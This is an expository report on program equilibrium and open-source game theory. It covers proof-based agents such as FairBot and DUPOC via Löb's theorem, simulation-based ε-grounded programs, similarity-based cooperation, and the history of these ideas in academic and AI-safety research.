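
McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz may not all have worked independently of one another. Nakayama treats Rubinstein's program as another presentation of Howard's. Tennenholtz lists neither McAfee nor J. V. Howard in his references, but he cites an encyclopedia entry for work on conditional moves by "Howard and Danielson" and doesn't say which Howard he means. Even if there were only two independent inventions, both came from outside AI safety.

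The open-source setting, CliqueBot and the folk theorems are therefore parallel inventions. The fragility problem also came from academic research, since Howard and Nakayama had both described it before 2008. Any claim of direct descent from AI-safety decision theory must depend on how later researchers solved the fragility problem.

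## Programs that cooperate by proof

Barasz and colleagues solved the fragility problem by having a program reason about what its opponent will do instead of comparing source code. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects, so an extra space in the opponent's code makes no difference. The difficult case is when two FairBots play each other, because each looks for a proof about a program that is itself looking for a proof, but Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate.

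### Löb's theorem

FairBot's proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs and proofs because logicians can encode both as numbers. Write □φ for "PA has a proof of the statement φ", and → for "if … then". Löb's theorem is:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □φ → φ only if it can also prove φ, even though mathematicians trust PA to prove only truths. Suppose φ is "0 = 1". Then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

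The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If PA proves this sentence, then φ." A standard construction, much like the one that lets a program contain its own code, produces a Ψ that PA can prove equivalent to □Ψ → φ. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. The following reasoning then works inside PA:

1. Suppose PA has a proof of Ψ. It then also has a proof of □Ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent.
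2. Whenever PA has a proof of something, it can also prove that it has one. So it has a proof of □Ψ.
3. Together, these two proofs give a proof of φ. So □Ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption, □φ → φ. So □Ψ → φ.
5. Step 4 is equivalent to Ψ, so PA has now proved Ψ.
6. PA can therefore prove □Ψ and, by step 4, φ.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

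1. If PA proves A, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. So □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. By step 1, B and A are then both true. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and each player gets 1. The match ends in cooperation because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and defects only by default. Mutual defection looks just as consistent at first, since two FairBots that found no proof would both defect.

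If PA proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too. Two FairBots can cooperate without using the same axioms. Barasz and colleagues show that a FairBot using PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent".

### PrudentBot and modal agents

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates. FairBot gets a payoff of 1 from this match, but could have had 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra payoff. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

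| Opponent | FairBot's payoff | PrudentBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 1 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 1 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 1 |

The second check needs a stronger set of axioms than the first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. Proving that this search fails requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot prove. PrudentBot therefore makes the second check in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. If it used PA for both checks, it could not cooperate with itself.

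Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to defend defecting against a program that always cooperates, which may seem mean. A person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could "defect" by mutating and putting the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, yet nobody thinks the person owes it a favour in return. The example is less convincing when applied to a program that somebody wrote to be cooperative. Critch and colleagues give a different reason to be interested in PrudentBot, which is that it could drive CooperateBots out of a population of programs. That would make it harder for DefectBots to survive, because they depend on exploiting CooperateBots.

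FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents, which means their moves depend only on what is provable about how an opponent acts towards them and towards certain simpler programs. FairBot, for example, cooperates with X exactly when □(X cooperates with FairBot), where □ means "it is provable that". Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent always treats two opponents alike if PA can prove that they behave alike, however differently they are written. Modal agents therefore avoid the fragility of CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, since it defects against a reworded version of itself.

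PrudentBot's use of a third program, DefectBot, is essential. A modal agent that searches only for proofs about its own match can prove that FairBot and CooperateBot will both cooperate, so it cannot tell them apart. If it cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

No modal agent is best against every opponent, because for any two that ever act differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues also describe a series of increasingly cautious FairBots. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with FairBots far enough along the series. They suggest that PrudentBot is good enough against the programs one might expect to meet, but they have not formalized that claim.

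### Searching with a limit

PA has infinitely many proofs, so a program that checked them one by one would search forever if the proof it was looking for did not exist, and would never defect. Barasz and colleagues defined modal agents as logical formulas rather than as programs that finish running, and an algorithm can calculate from those formulas what the agents do. They wrote that logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and that with the right parameters all their results would hold for programs with such limits.

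Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and applied it to these games. The preprint contrasts cooperation through Löb's theorem with the fragile tests for identical code in Tennenholtz's and Fortnow's work. The journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem* (Critch, 2019). According to *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, a post on Critch's blog, the result shows that infinite computing power does not cause the strange behaviour of these programs.

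Let *p*[*k*] be a statement about a number *k*, such as "two FairBots that search proofs of up to *k* characters cooperate". Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most *n* characters". In the form that Critch and colleagues use, the bounded theorem is:

Suppose the proof system can prove that, for every *k* above some number *k*₁, □ₙ*p*[*k*] → *p*[*k*], where *n* = *f*(*k*). Then the system can prove *p*[*k*] for every *k* above some number *k*₂.

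The condition on proof length is that *f* must be computable and increasing, and must eventually stay above a constant multiple of the logarithm of *k*. A proof about a program with limit *k* has to mention *k*, and the number of digits needed to write *k* is roughly proportional to its logarithm. A billion, for example, takes 30 binary digits. Critch and colleagues also assume that the system can check its own proofs efficiently. If a proof has *k* characters, proving that it is valid must take at most a fixed multiple of *k* characters.

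For two FairBots with the same limit, *f*(*k*) is *k*. If a proof of their cooperation fits within *k* characters, both find it and cooperate, so the theorem applies. It provides a single proof that covers all sufficiently large *k*. Applying that proof to a particular *k* adds only about as many characters as it takes to write *k*, so the whole proof fits within the limit once *k* is large enough, though the theorem does not give a threshold.

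Other researchers have tried to avoid Löb's theorem instead of using it. Earlier AI-safety researchers had treated the theorem as an obstacle to trusting a successor program. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics in which this obstacle does not arise and presents them as a complement to Critch's approach. It is still an open question whether programs built on these logics would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

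### DUPOC and CUPOD

Critch and colleagues call the study of programs that read each other's code "open-source game theory", a term from the title of Critch's 2019 article. They apply the term whether or not the people who choose the programs are in equilibrium, and they argue that studying equilibria is premature if the designers cannot foresee how even a single match will end.

Two of their programs have opposite defaults. DUPOC(*k*), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version of FairBot that cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. CUPOD(*k*), "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it finds a proof within the same limit that its opponent will defect. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot because ten characters are too few to prove that DefectBot will defect. With a limit of a billion characters,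 or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

No opponent can exploit DUPOC, and CUPOD never exploits an opponent. With large limits, two CUPODs defect against each other and two DUPOCs cooperate, which is the opposite of what one might expect, since CUPOD seems nicer. If there were a short enough proof that two CUPODs defect, both would find it and defect. The bounded theorem then implies that such a proof exists. The same reasoning leads two DUPOCs to cooperate.

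Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics what would happen in the DUPOC match. After about five minutes of discussion, around 95% guessed that the searches would run out without finding a proof and both programs would defect. They usually reasoned that DUPOC would have to prove that DUPOC proves that DUPOC proves, and so on. The self-referential sentence Ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem avoids this regress.

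Two more programs reason about conditionals. CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation") looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Two CIMCICs cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's, and a CIMCIC and a DUPOC also cooperate. DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection") looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will defect. It defects against itself and against CUPOD. All these results hold when the limits on the proof search are large enough.

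The results do not require certainty about the opponent's move. In one variant of DUPOC, the program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least *q*. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q*. When *q* is at least 0.5, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1. For example, if *q* is 0.95, the probability that both cooperate is at least 90%.

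Critch and colleagues compare CUPOD to a company that cooperates only because it cannot predict what its partner will do. Full disclosure could push two such companies into mutual defection, so they recommend that institutions adopt policies more like DUPOC's before revealing their inner workings. This is an analogy, since a company's bylaws and culture are not a proof system, and nobody has tested it on real companies.

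### A concrete proof system

The paper poses ten open problems. Duclaux and colleagues answered three of them and part of a fourth.

| Open problem | Progress by Duclaux and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 1. Prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers to itself, without the sentence Ψ | Not addressed |
| 2. Find when a population containing DUPOCs evolves to reward cooperation that is easy to verify | Simulations of related populations, but no general conditions |
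| 3. DUPOC against CUPOD | DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, in their proof system |
| 4. Run two DUPOCs on an ordinary computer with an efficient search | Not addressed |
| 5. CUPOD against CIMCIC | Depends on an open question about proof length |
| 6. DUPOC against DIMCID | Both defect |
| 7. Extend the bounded theorem to the whole logic of provability | Not addressed |
| 8. Calculate the proof length that each match requires | Not addressed |
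| 9. Build a PrudentBot with a limited search | Built, though some of its matches depend on the same open question |
| 10. Build a similar program for a game with three actions | Not addressed |

*Open technical problem*, a post on the AI-safety forums, follows up on the first problem, and its author expects that such a proof is possible. The proof would make the theorem easier to explain, and Critch and colleagues hope it would also suggest how institutions could reason their way to cooperation.

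Critch and colleagues had conjectured the answer to the third problem. CUPOD is DUPOC with the two actions swapped, but they thought an argument from symmetry failed because swapping the actions in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues avoided this problem by building a proof system that treats the two actions alike. They added two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. They also devised a way of naming programs so that the names swap correctly along with the symbols. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length.

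DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD will cooperate with it, and CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC will defect against it. Swapping the actions turns one of these statements into the other, so with equal limits either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had proved that CUPOD would cooperate, which is impossible in a system that proves only truths. Both searches therefore fail, and each program falls back on its default. DUPOC defects and gets 2, while CUPOD cooperates and loses 1. This result holds for every limit, but only for proof systems with the required symmetry.

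Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a mistake in the 2022 paper by showing that DIMCID defects against every program once its limit is large enough. Critch and colleagues had set the match between DIMCID and CooperateBot as an exercise marked "easy" and gave the answer that both cooperate. DIMCID looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", which is logically the same as "I defect or my opponent defects". A proof that DIMCID defects would immediately give a proof of that statement, and DIMCID would then defect. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore defects whatever the opponent does. This also settles the sixth problem, because DUPOC cannot prove that DIMCID cooperates. IndignationBot, from Critch's blog post, likewise defects against every program, including CooperateBot.

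### Proving that a search has failed

Some matches remain undecided because a program may need to prove that another program's search fails. One can always prove whether a search through all proofs of up to *k* characters succeeds, but the proof that it fails may be longer than *k* characters.

Suppose a program cooperates if it finds a proof, at most *k* characters long, that it will defect, and otherwise defects. It can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so it defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within the same limit, there would be a proof within *k* characters that this program defects, and the search would have found it. So for at least some failed searches, any proof of the failure is longer than the search's own limit.

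For any fixed *n*, Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that none of its own proofs of up to *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. This proof must have at least *n*^ε symbols, for some small positive ε, but logicians do not know whether about *n* symbols are enough. Duclaux and colleagues decided 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, counting each program against itself, and reduced the other nine to questions of this kind. They show that a positive answer in any of the nine would settle the question about proof length for their system.

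The gap matters most for PrudentBot. Its second check often requires proving that a search fails, and the original version used the stronger system PA+1 for this. Duclaux and colleagues' version runs both checks in the same system with the same limit. Depending on the answer to the open question, it either cooperates with itself and with DUPOC or defects against both. Barasz and colleagues' claim that their results carry over to limited programs is therefore less certain for PrudentBot than for FairBot. The claim might still hold with a larger limit for the second check, since it allows for a suitable choice of parameters.

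Duclaux and colleagues checked their work in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, verifies every step of a proof. They report that this is the first machine-checked treatment of open-source games with limits on proof length, though they credit an earlier project, also from 2026, with one for modal agents with unlimited searches. Their Lean code has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Because the kernel rejects invalid proofs, readers do not need to trust the agents, but they do need to check that ten basic definitions express what the researchers intended.

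Some 96,000 of those lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs with a limited amount of work, which Critch and colleagues had assumed. In their 2022 paper, they assumed that the work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved only that it grows no faster than the sixteenth power of the length, and showed that this is enough for the bounded theorem. Cooperation between two DUPOCs therefore no longer depends on an unproved assumption about the proof system.

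They also simulated populations in which programs meet at random and those with above-average payoffs become more common. With eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. These simulations assume that the proofs in the undecided matches do not fit within the limit. When the proofs were assumed to fit, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation. The result also depends on which programs are included. When the researchers added two that defect specifically against DUPOC or CUPOD, the share was 97.5%.

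### Limits of cooperation by proof

All the theorems assume that each program receives the other's exact code. Barasz and colleagues call this assumption notably artificial. They warn against applying their results directly to people, because even when people read each other impressively well, as they sometimes can, this bears little resemblance to what modal agents do. They consider governments and companies closer analogues, but not straightforward ones.

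Duclaux and colleagues relaxed the assumption by giving each program only a probability distribution over which opponent it faces. A version of DUPOC cooperates if the total probability of opponents that would provably cooperate with it is high enough. This version can be exploited, because the actual opponent may not be one of them. In the setting where programs that behaved similarly were hard to tell apart, a threshold of 80% made full cooperation an equilibrium only once a signal about the opponent's identity removed 48% of the uncertainty. Programs that required certainty needed the opponent's exact code. These figures come from a set of eight small programs, so they don't indicate how much real systems would need to know about each other.

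The time needed to search for a proof is a more practical obstacle. Critch and colleagues' sample code tries every string of characters in alphabetical order. With 100 possible characters, even a 50-character proof would be one of about 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. They reply that the programmer can choose the search order. If both programs try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But this works only if the programmers know roughly what the other program will look like. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and tolerance for different designs, so the programmers again need some of the prior agreement that CliqueBot requires. Duclaux and colleagues' work in Lean does not remove the obstacle. They consider the searches impractical to run, and they prove what the programs would do without running them.

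Outside the prisoner's dilemma, the method may not determine which outcome programs should aim for. Mutual cooperation is the obvious goal for two FairBots, but some other games have several outcomes that similar players might reasonably choose. Programs of this kind can enforce an agreement in those games, but they still have to agree on one. Barasz and colleagues say that their approach turns such games into coordination or bargaining problems and offers no insight into solving them. They expect the difficulty to grow with more players, as when three programs must divide a prize that they lose unless a majority agrees on the split.

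Even one extra action makes cooperation by proof harder. In the tenth open problem, players can also "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. A sensible program would first search for a proof of mutual cooperation. If that failed, it would search for a proof of mutual defection, which is better for both players than mutual encroachment, and it would encroach only if both searches failed. The second step depends on the first search failing, and programs with limited searches may be unable to prove such failures.

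### What the papers cite and reuse

Barasz and colleagues took the open-source setting from the earlier academic papers. For decision theory, they cite a 2006 book by Gary Drescher and a 2013 comparison of decision algorithms by Alex Altair. They compare the exchange of source code to Newcomb's problem. They thank Dai, Nesov and Slepnev in their acknowledgements, and reproduce Slepnev's proof about two FairBots with his permission. But FairBot does not follow FDT or UDT, because it runs a fixed test and never calculates an expected payoff.

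Critch's articles adapt the FairBot result to programs with limited proof searches. He wrote the 2019 version at MIRI. The 2022 paper, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, uses his theorem in most of its main results. It also poses open problems based on PrudentBot and a computer program for modal agents from the MIRI group. It cites nothing on Newcomb's problem, FDT or UDT.

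Duclaux and colleagues, who work mainly at ETH Zürich, reuse DUPOC, CUPOD, PrudentBot and the bounded theorem, and take some of their simpler programs from a 2013 tournament on LessWrong. Their results concern programs and proofs that came out of decision theory, but they do not cite the literature on FDT or UDT either, so a count of citations to decision theory would miss the connection.

The technique of cooperation by proof came directly from AI-safety decision theory, though academics had independently invented the setting. Each later paper depends on a construction or theorem from an earlier one, and the chain leads back to Slepnev's draft and the forum discussions of UDT. Researchers outside AI safety might also have found the technique, since Löb's theorem had been in print for more than fifty years.

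## Programs that cooperate by simulation or by similarity

A program can also predict its opponent's move by running the opponent. This is often easier than proving something about the opponent, especially if it contains a large neural network. The forum post *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* points out that the obvious design, a program that runs its opponent and copies its move, never finishes against another program of the same design. The first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on without either choosing a move.

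### A small chance of cooperating outright

*Robust program equilibrium* breaks the loop with randomness. Oesterheld's program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the resulting move. When two of these programs meet, each run has probability ε of ending the chain of simulations, so the chain eventually ends. The last run cooperates, the run before it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore always cooperate and get a payoff of 1.

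Now suppose that one player submits a program that cooperates with probability *q*. The ε-grounded program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. With the payoffs used throughout this report, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so the deviator expects

2[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 2ε + *q*(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, this rises with *q* and reaches 1 when *q* = 1. If ε is exactly 1/2, it equals 1 for every *q*. So full cooperation is a best reply whenever ε is at most 1/2, and two ε-grounded programs then form a program equilibrium.

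A smaller ε gives a defector less to exploit but makes the programs slower. Running either player's program leads to an average of 1/ε program runs in total, including the first.

| ε | Expected runs when two ε-grounded programs meet | Payoff of a program that always defects | Payoff of the ε-grounded program against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

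*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, another forum post, also makes the common complaint about long run times. Filan finds it wasteful for two programs to call each other repeatedly when it's obvious how the chain of calls will end. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a clever compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, could recognise the pattern, draw the length of the chain at random, and work out the result without making the calls.

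Oesterheld compares the ε-grounded program to tit for tat. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, when tit for tat always cooperates, and simulating the opponent corresponds to looking at its move in the previous round. The paper extends the idea to other two-player games. Any strategy for a repeated game that depends only on the opponent's last move can be turned into a program for the one-shot game, and the program is as exploitable as the original strategy. Tit for tat loses a little to a player who always defects, because it cooperates once before seeing any of the opponent's moves, and the ε-grounded program loses ε for the same reason.

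### Meeting a program that looks for proofs

One programmer might write a program that simulates its opponent, while another writes one that searches for proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines whether such programs cooperate with each other. In the simplest case, which Oesterheld explained to Filan, the proof-based program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is easy to prove against an ε-grounded program, which either cooperates outright or copies the proof-based program's move, assumed here to be cooperation. The proof-based program therefore cooperates, and so does the ε-grounded program.

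Showing that the original FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded program again requires Löb's theorem. If FairBot can prove that the ε-grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and the ε-grounded program then cooperates too, because cooperation is the only move it can copy. So if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

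Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and proof "two sides of the same coin", because a simulation that finishes is a proof of what the simulated program does. This compatibility is a clear advantage over CliqueBot for programmers who have never spoken to each other, because they can write different programs, and even use different methods, and still cooperate.

### Cooperating with unconditional cooperators

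Like FairBot, the ε-grounded program cooperates with CooperateBot, although defecting would earn it more. Filan calls this "pretty sad".

Oesterheld thinks that whether to cooperate with CooperateBot depends on where the opponent came from. There is no reason to cooperate with a rock that has the word "cooperate" written on it. But an opponent who knows the literature might have picked a program at random from a hierarchy. The lowest program is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that faces CooperateBot may then be in a simulation run by the program one level up. If the two levels are equally likely, defecting gains 1 if the opponent is CooperateBot and loses 2 if it is the program running the simulation.

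Filan was not fully persuaded, because the world contains many more water bottles than strategists and people do submit naive programs to tournaments. Oesterheld accepted the point about tournaments. He guessed that around 30% of entries do nothing useful, and said that a contestant should mostly try to exploit those entries.

Even a programmer who wants to exploit CooperateBot would find it hard to do so in a principled way. The program has to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. In a repeated game it could defect once and observe the response, but in a single game it has to reason about a move it may never make, which is the difficulty with counterfactuals that Demski and Garrabrant describe. Simulation does not solve this, because Filan could not see how a program would specify "a version of me that defects" for its opponent to face. PrudentBot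 instead checks how its opponent treats DefectBot. Oesterheld considers that a somewhat different question, since an opponent's behaviour towards DefectBot need not show how it would respond to PrudentBot's own defection.

### More players and longer memories

The ε-grounded program may never halt if each run starts more than one simulation on average. With three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average, or 1.8 when ε is 0.1, so runs multiply faster than they end. By Cooper and colleagues' formula, each of the three programs then has an ε/(1 − ε) chance, or about 11%, of ever halting.

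In some three-player games, such as a three-player prisoner's dilemma, each program needs only one simulation. It can pick one of the others at random, simulate it, and copy its action. If ε is at most 1/3, a player who defects provokes defection from the others often enough to make defecting unprofitable. It doesn't matter who defected first, because defection punishes everybody.

Cooper and colleagues construct a game in which it does matter. Players 2 and 3 can each either give 3 to everyone, including themselves, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from one of the other two and give it to the other. If nobody defects and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting. To deter this, player 1 must take 3 from player 2 and player 3 must also withhold its contribution, so that player 2 loses 6 in total. But if player 1's single simulation shows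 player 3 defecting, player 3 may only have been punishing player 2, so player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

Their solution gives each program a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. The position of the first number below ε determines which round of an imaginary repeated game the program is in. If the first number in the list is below ε, the program is in round one and moves without simulating anyone. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front, which puts them in earlier rounds. Every run therefore stops at the same number, however many opponents there are. The program can base its move on the whole imaginary history, which allows strategies that the earlier version could not use, such as never cooperating again with a player who has defected once.

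If ε is small and the programs repeat every simulation, this method's expected running time is infinite, even though the programs always finish eventually. Most of the simulations are duplicates, so the programs can store the results and look them up. The expected running time is then finite and grows no faster than a power of 1/ε.

### Shared and private randomness

What these programs can achieve depends on whether they all receive the same random numbers. If they do, all the players simulate the same imaginary game. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs can then support any combination of payoffs that players could reach by correlating their moves, provided each player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff. This goes further in one respect than Tennenholtz's theorem, which covers only moves that players choose independently. For example, the shared numbers can serve as the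 fair coin that gives each player an average of 5 in Kalai and colleagues' game, where two players can fight or relinquish.

To get the theorem's payoffs, the programmers must agree in advance on a source of random numbers and a value of ε. If their values of ε differ slightly, the programs still halt, but the match with a repeated game no longer holds. The programs must also punish any player whose move depends on private random numbers, which would be awkward if, for example, a player needed to choose a secret password.

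Without shared random numbers, each program has to feed its own into the simulations. Oesterheld describes how this can make punishment fail. In one player's simulation, two players catch a third defecting and jointly punish her, while in the other player's simulation everyone cooperates. In the actual game, only the first player punishes, so the defector may get away with it.

Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates and 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order take 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if two do so, each pirate gets 9 whatever the third does. Two pirates can therefore limit the third to 9, so with shared randomness the programs can sustain the outcome in which each gets 10.

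With private randomness they cannot. Pirate 1 can defect with probability 3/4 and base the decision on the random number just after the one that ends the count. Removing numbers from the front of the list does not affect that number, so each of the other two pirates sees pirate 1 defect in either every simulated round or none. Each sees a defection only three-quarters of the time, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 really does. Pirate 1 therefore gains by defecting, whether the others respond by hiring a lawyer or by defecting. In the first case, both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. In the second, pirate 1 averages about 10.66.

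Cooper and colleagues prove that no other simulation-based design can support the pirates' equal split, so long as programs may not punish one another by running forever. Their definition covers programs that learn about their opponents only by running them. It also restricts which programs an opponent may be run against, because a program could otherwise reintroduce text comparison by checking how its opponent behaves towards CliqueBot. Tennenholtz's fragile text-matching programs can support the equal split, so programs that respond only to behaviour cannot support every outcome that text matching can. Exactly which payoffs simulation can support without shared randomness is still an open question.

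The loss does not matter in many simple games. If each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, private randomness is enough to support every combination of payoffs that independent moves can produce and that gives each player more than their minimax payoff. The prisoner's dilemma in this report meets this condition because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The three-player game with the punisher also meets it, and the programs there can sustain full cooperation if ε is below 1/6.

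### When only one player simulates

If only one player simulates, no loop can arise, and that player can run the other's program any number of times. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then be greedy and keep all of it, or be fair and return $4.

Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulation is fair. Player 2 can exploit this by being greedy at random a quarter of the time, which earns an average of $2.25 instead of the $2 from always being fair. If player 1's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both are fair, the same strategy earns about $1.69, and player 2's best reply is to always be fair. If both players' programs simulate each other by the method above, they cannot sustain this outcome with private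 randomness.

*Game theory with simulation of other players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. Cooper and colleagues consider it much less closely related to their own work technically, but its trust game shows how putting a price on simulation changes the incentives.

Suppose player 1 can pay *c* to see the move that player 2's program will make. If player 2 were always fair, player 1 would have no reason to pay for the simulation, but if player 1 never paid, player 2 would be greedy. So in an equilibrium where player 1 sometimes sends the money, both must randomise. Player 1 simulates two-thirds of the time and otherwise sends the money without simulating, which makes greed and fairness equally profitable for player 2. Player 2 is greedy with probability *c*/3, which makes simulating and sending without simulating equally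 good for player 1.

If simulation costs $0.30, player 2 is greedy 10% of the time. Player 1 then averages $3.60 and player 2 averages $2, compared with $3 and nothing if player 1 has no way to check and keeps the money. A lower price makes greed rarer, but some remains at any price above zero. Above $0.75, player 1 would rather keep the money. Simulation makes trust possible but does not guarantee it, because even at a low price there is another equilibrium in which player 1 keeps the money without checking.

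### Seeing only a similarity score

Often an agent can neither read nor run its counterpart's program. Duclaux and colleagues point out that two AI agents may know little about each other except that they come from the same company or are based on the same model. They cite games that Oesterheld and co-authors studied in 2023, in which each program receives a single number measuring its similarity to its opponent's program and uses that number to choose a move or to randomize between moves.

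In the prisoner's dilemma, a program might cooperate if the two programs are similar enough according to the score, and otherwise defect. If both players submit this program, the programs match perfectly and each player gets 1. If one player instead submits a program that always defects, and the difference is detectable from the score, both get 0. This program is like CliqueBot but tolerates small differences, so an extra space in the code need not cause defection.

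The score does not have to be perfect. If a program that always defects is mistaken for a near-copy 20% of the time, its owner averages 0.4, which is still less than 1. What the score measures matters much more. If it compares text, a player could copy the opponent's program, change the one line that determines its move, and still have the program rated a near-copy. A useful score would have to reflect how the programs behave, particularly when each is deciding whether to cooperate.

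In the twin prisoner's dilemma, similarity leads EDT and FDT agents to cooperate, but not CDT agents. When the opponent's program reacts to a similarity score, however, a player who submits a program that defects causes the opponent's program to defect too. A programmer who follows CDT would therefore also choose the cooperative program, so the result does not depend on which decision theory is right.

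### Tennenholtz, the forums and copies

Most of this work extends academic game theory. *Robust program equilibrium* presents its program as a fix for the fragility of Tennenholtz's equilibrium and takes its strategies from the study of repeated games. Cooper and colleagues use Tennenholtz's theorem as the benchmark for their programs. They discuss cooperation by proof as a rival method but use none of its proofs and cite nothing on Newcomb's problem, FDT or UDT.

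The ε-grounded program itself has a closer connection to the forums. In 2013, people discussing a LessWrong tournament for open-source programs described a program that simulates its opponent and copies the result, but cooperates with a small probability to stop the simulations from looping forever. A footnote in Oesterheld's paper mentions a later forum comment by Jessica Taylor with essentially the same program, written for players who can consult an oracle about each other's behaviour. It is plausible that the program came directly from the forums, since the idea appeared there first and Oesterheld knew at least one version of it by the time he published. The evidence is weaker than for cooperation by proof, because anyone who knew tit for tat and wanted to stop the loop might have thought of the same trick.

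Similarity-based cooperation comes closest to the question AI-safety researchers asked about copies. Oesterheld, who has worked on both program equilibrium and cooperation with copies, told Filan that the literature on copies is related to program equilibrium but "to some extent independent" of it. The twin prisoner's dilemma came from philosophy, so an interest in similar players is not by itself evidence of AI-safety influence. The similarity games are better classed as an extension of Tennenholtz's setting, though AI-safety decision theory may have helped motivate them. The theorems about which payoffs simulation can support also belong to the academic line of research, even though Cooper began that project while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

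## Language models that write and read strategic programs

People first played open-source games in small online tournaments. Filan took part in one on Manifold, a prediction-market site, where contestants wrote very short JavaScript programs to play the prisoner's dilemma. The rules disqualified any program that ran too long. Some contestants still wrote clever programs, but many wrote ones that just searched the opponent's code for a string that meant "I will cooperate with you" and cooperated if they found it.

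A program can easily fool this kind of check by containing the string and still defecting. Oesterheld thinks the winner of an earlier tournament, held around 2014, did this. He told Filan that such contests are "a little bit nonsense" because the keyword checks don't track the strategic situation. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code proved so fragile in LessWrong's 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The next tournament gave programs a safe way to run their opponents instead.

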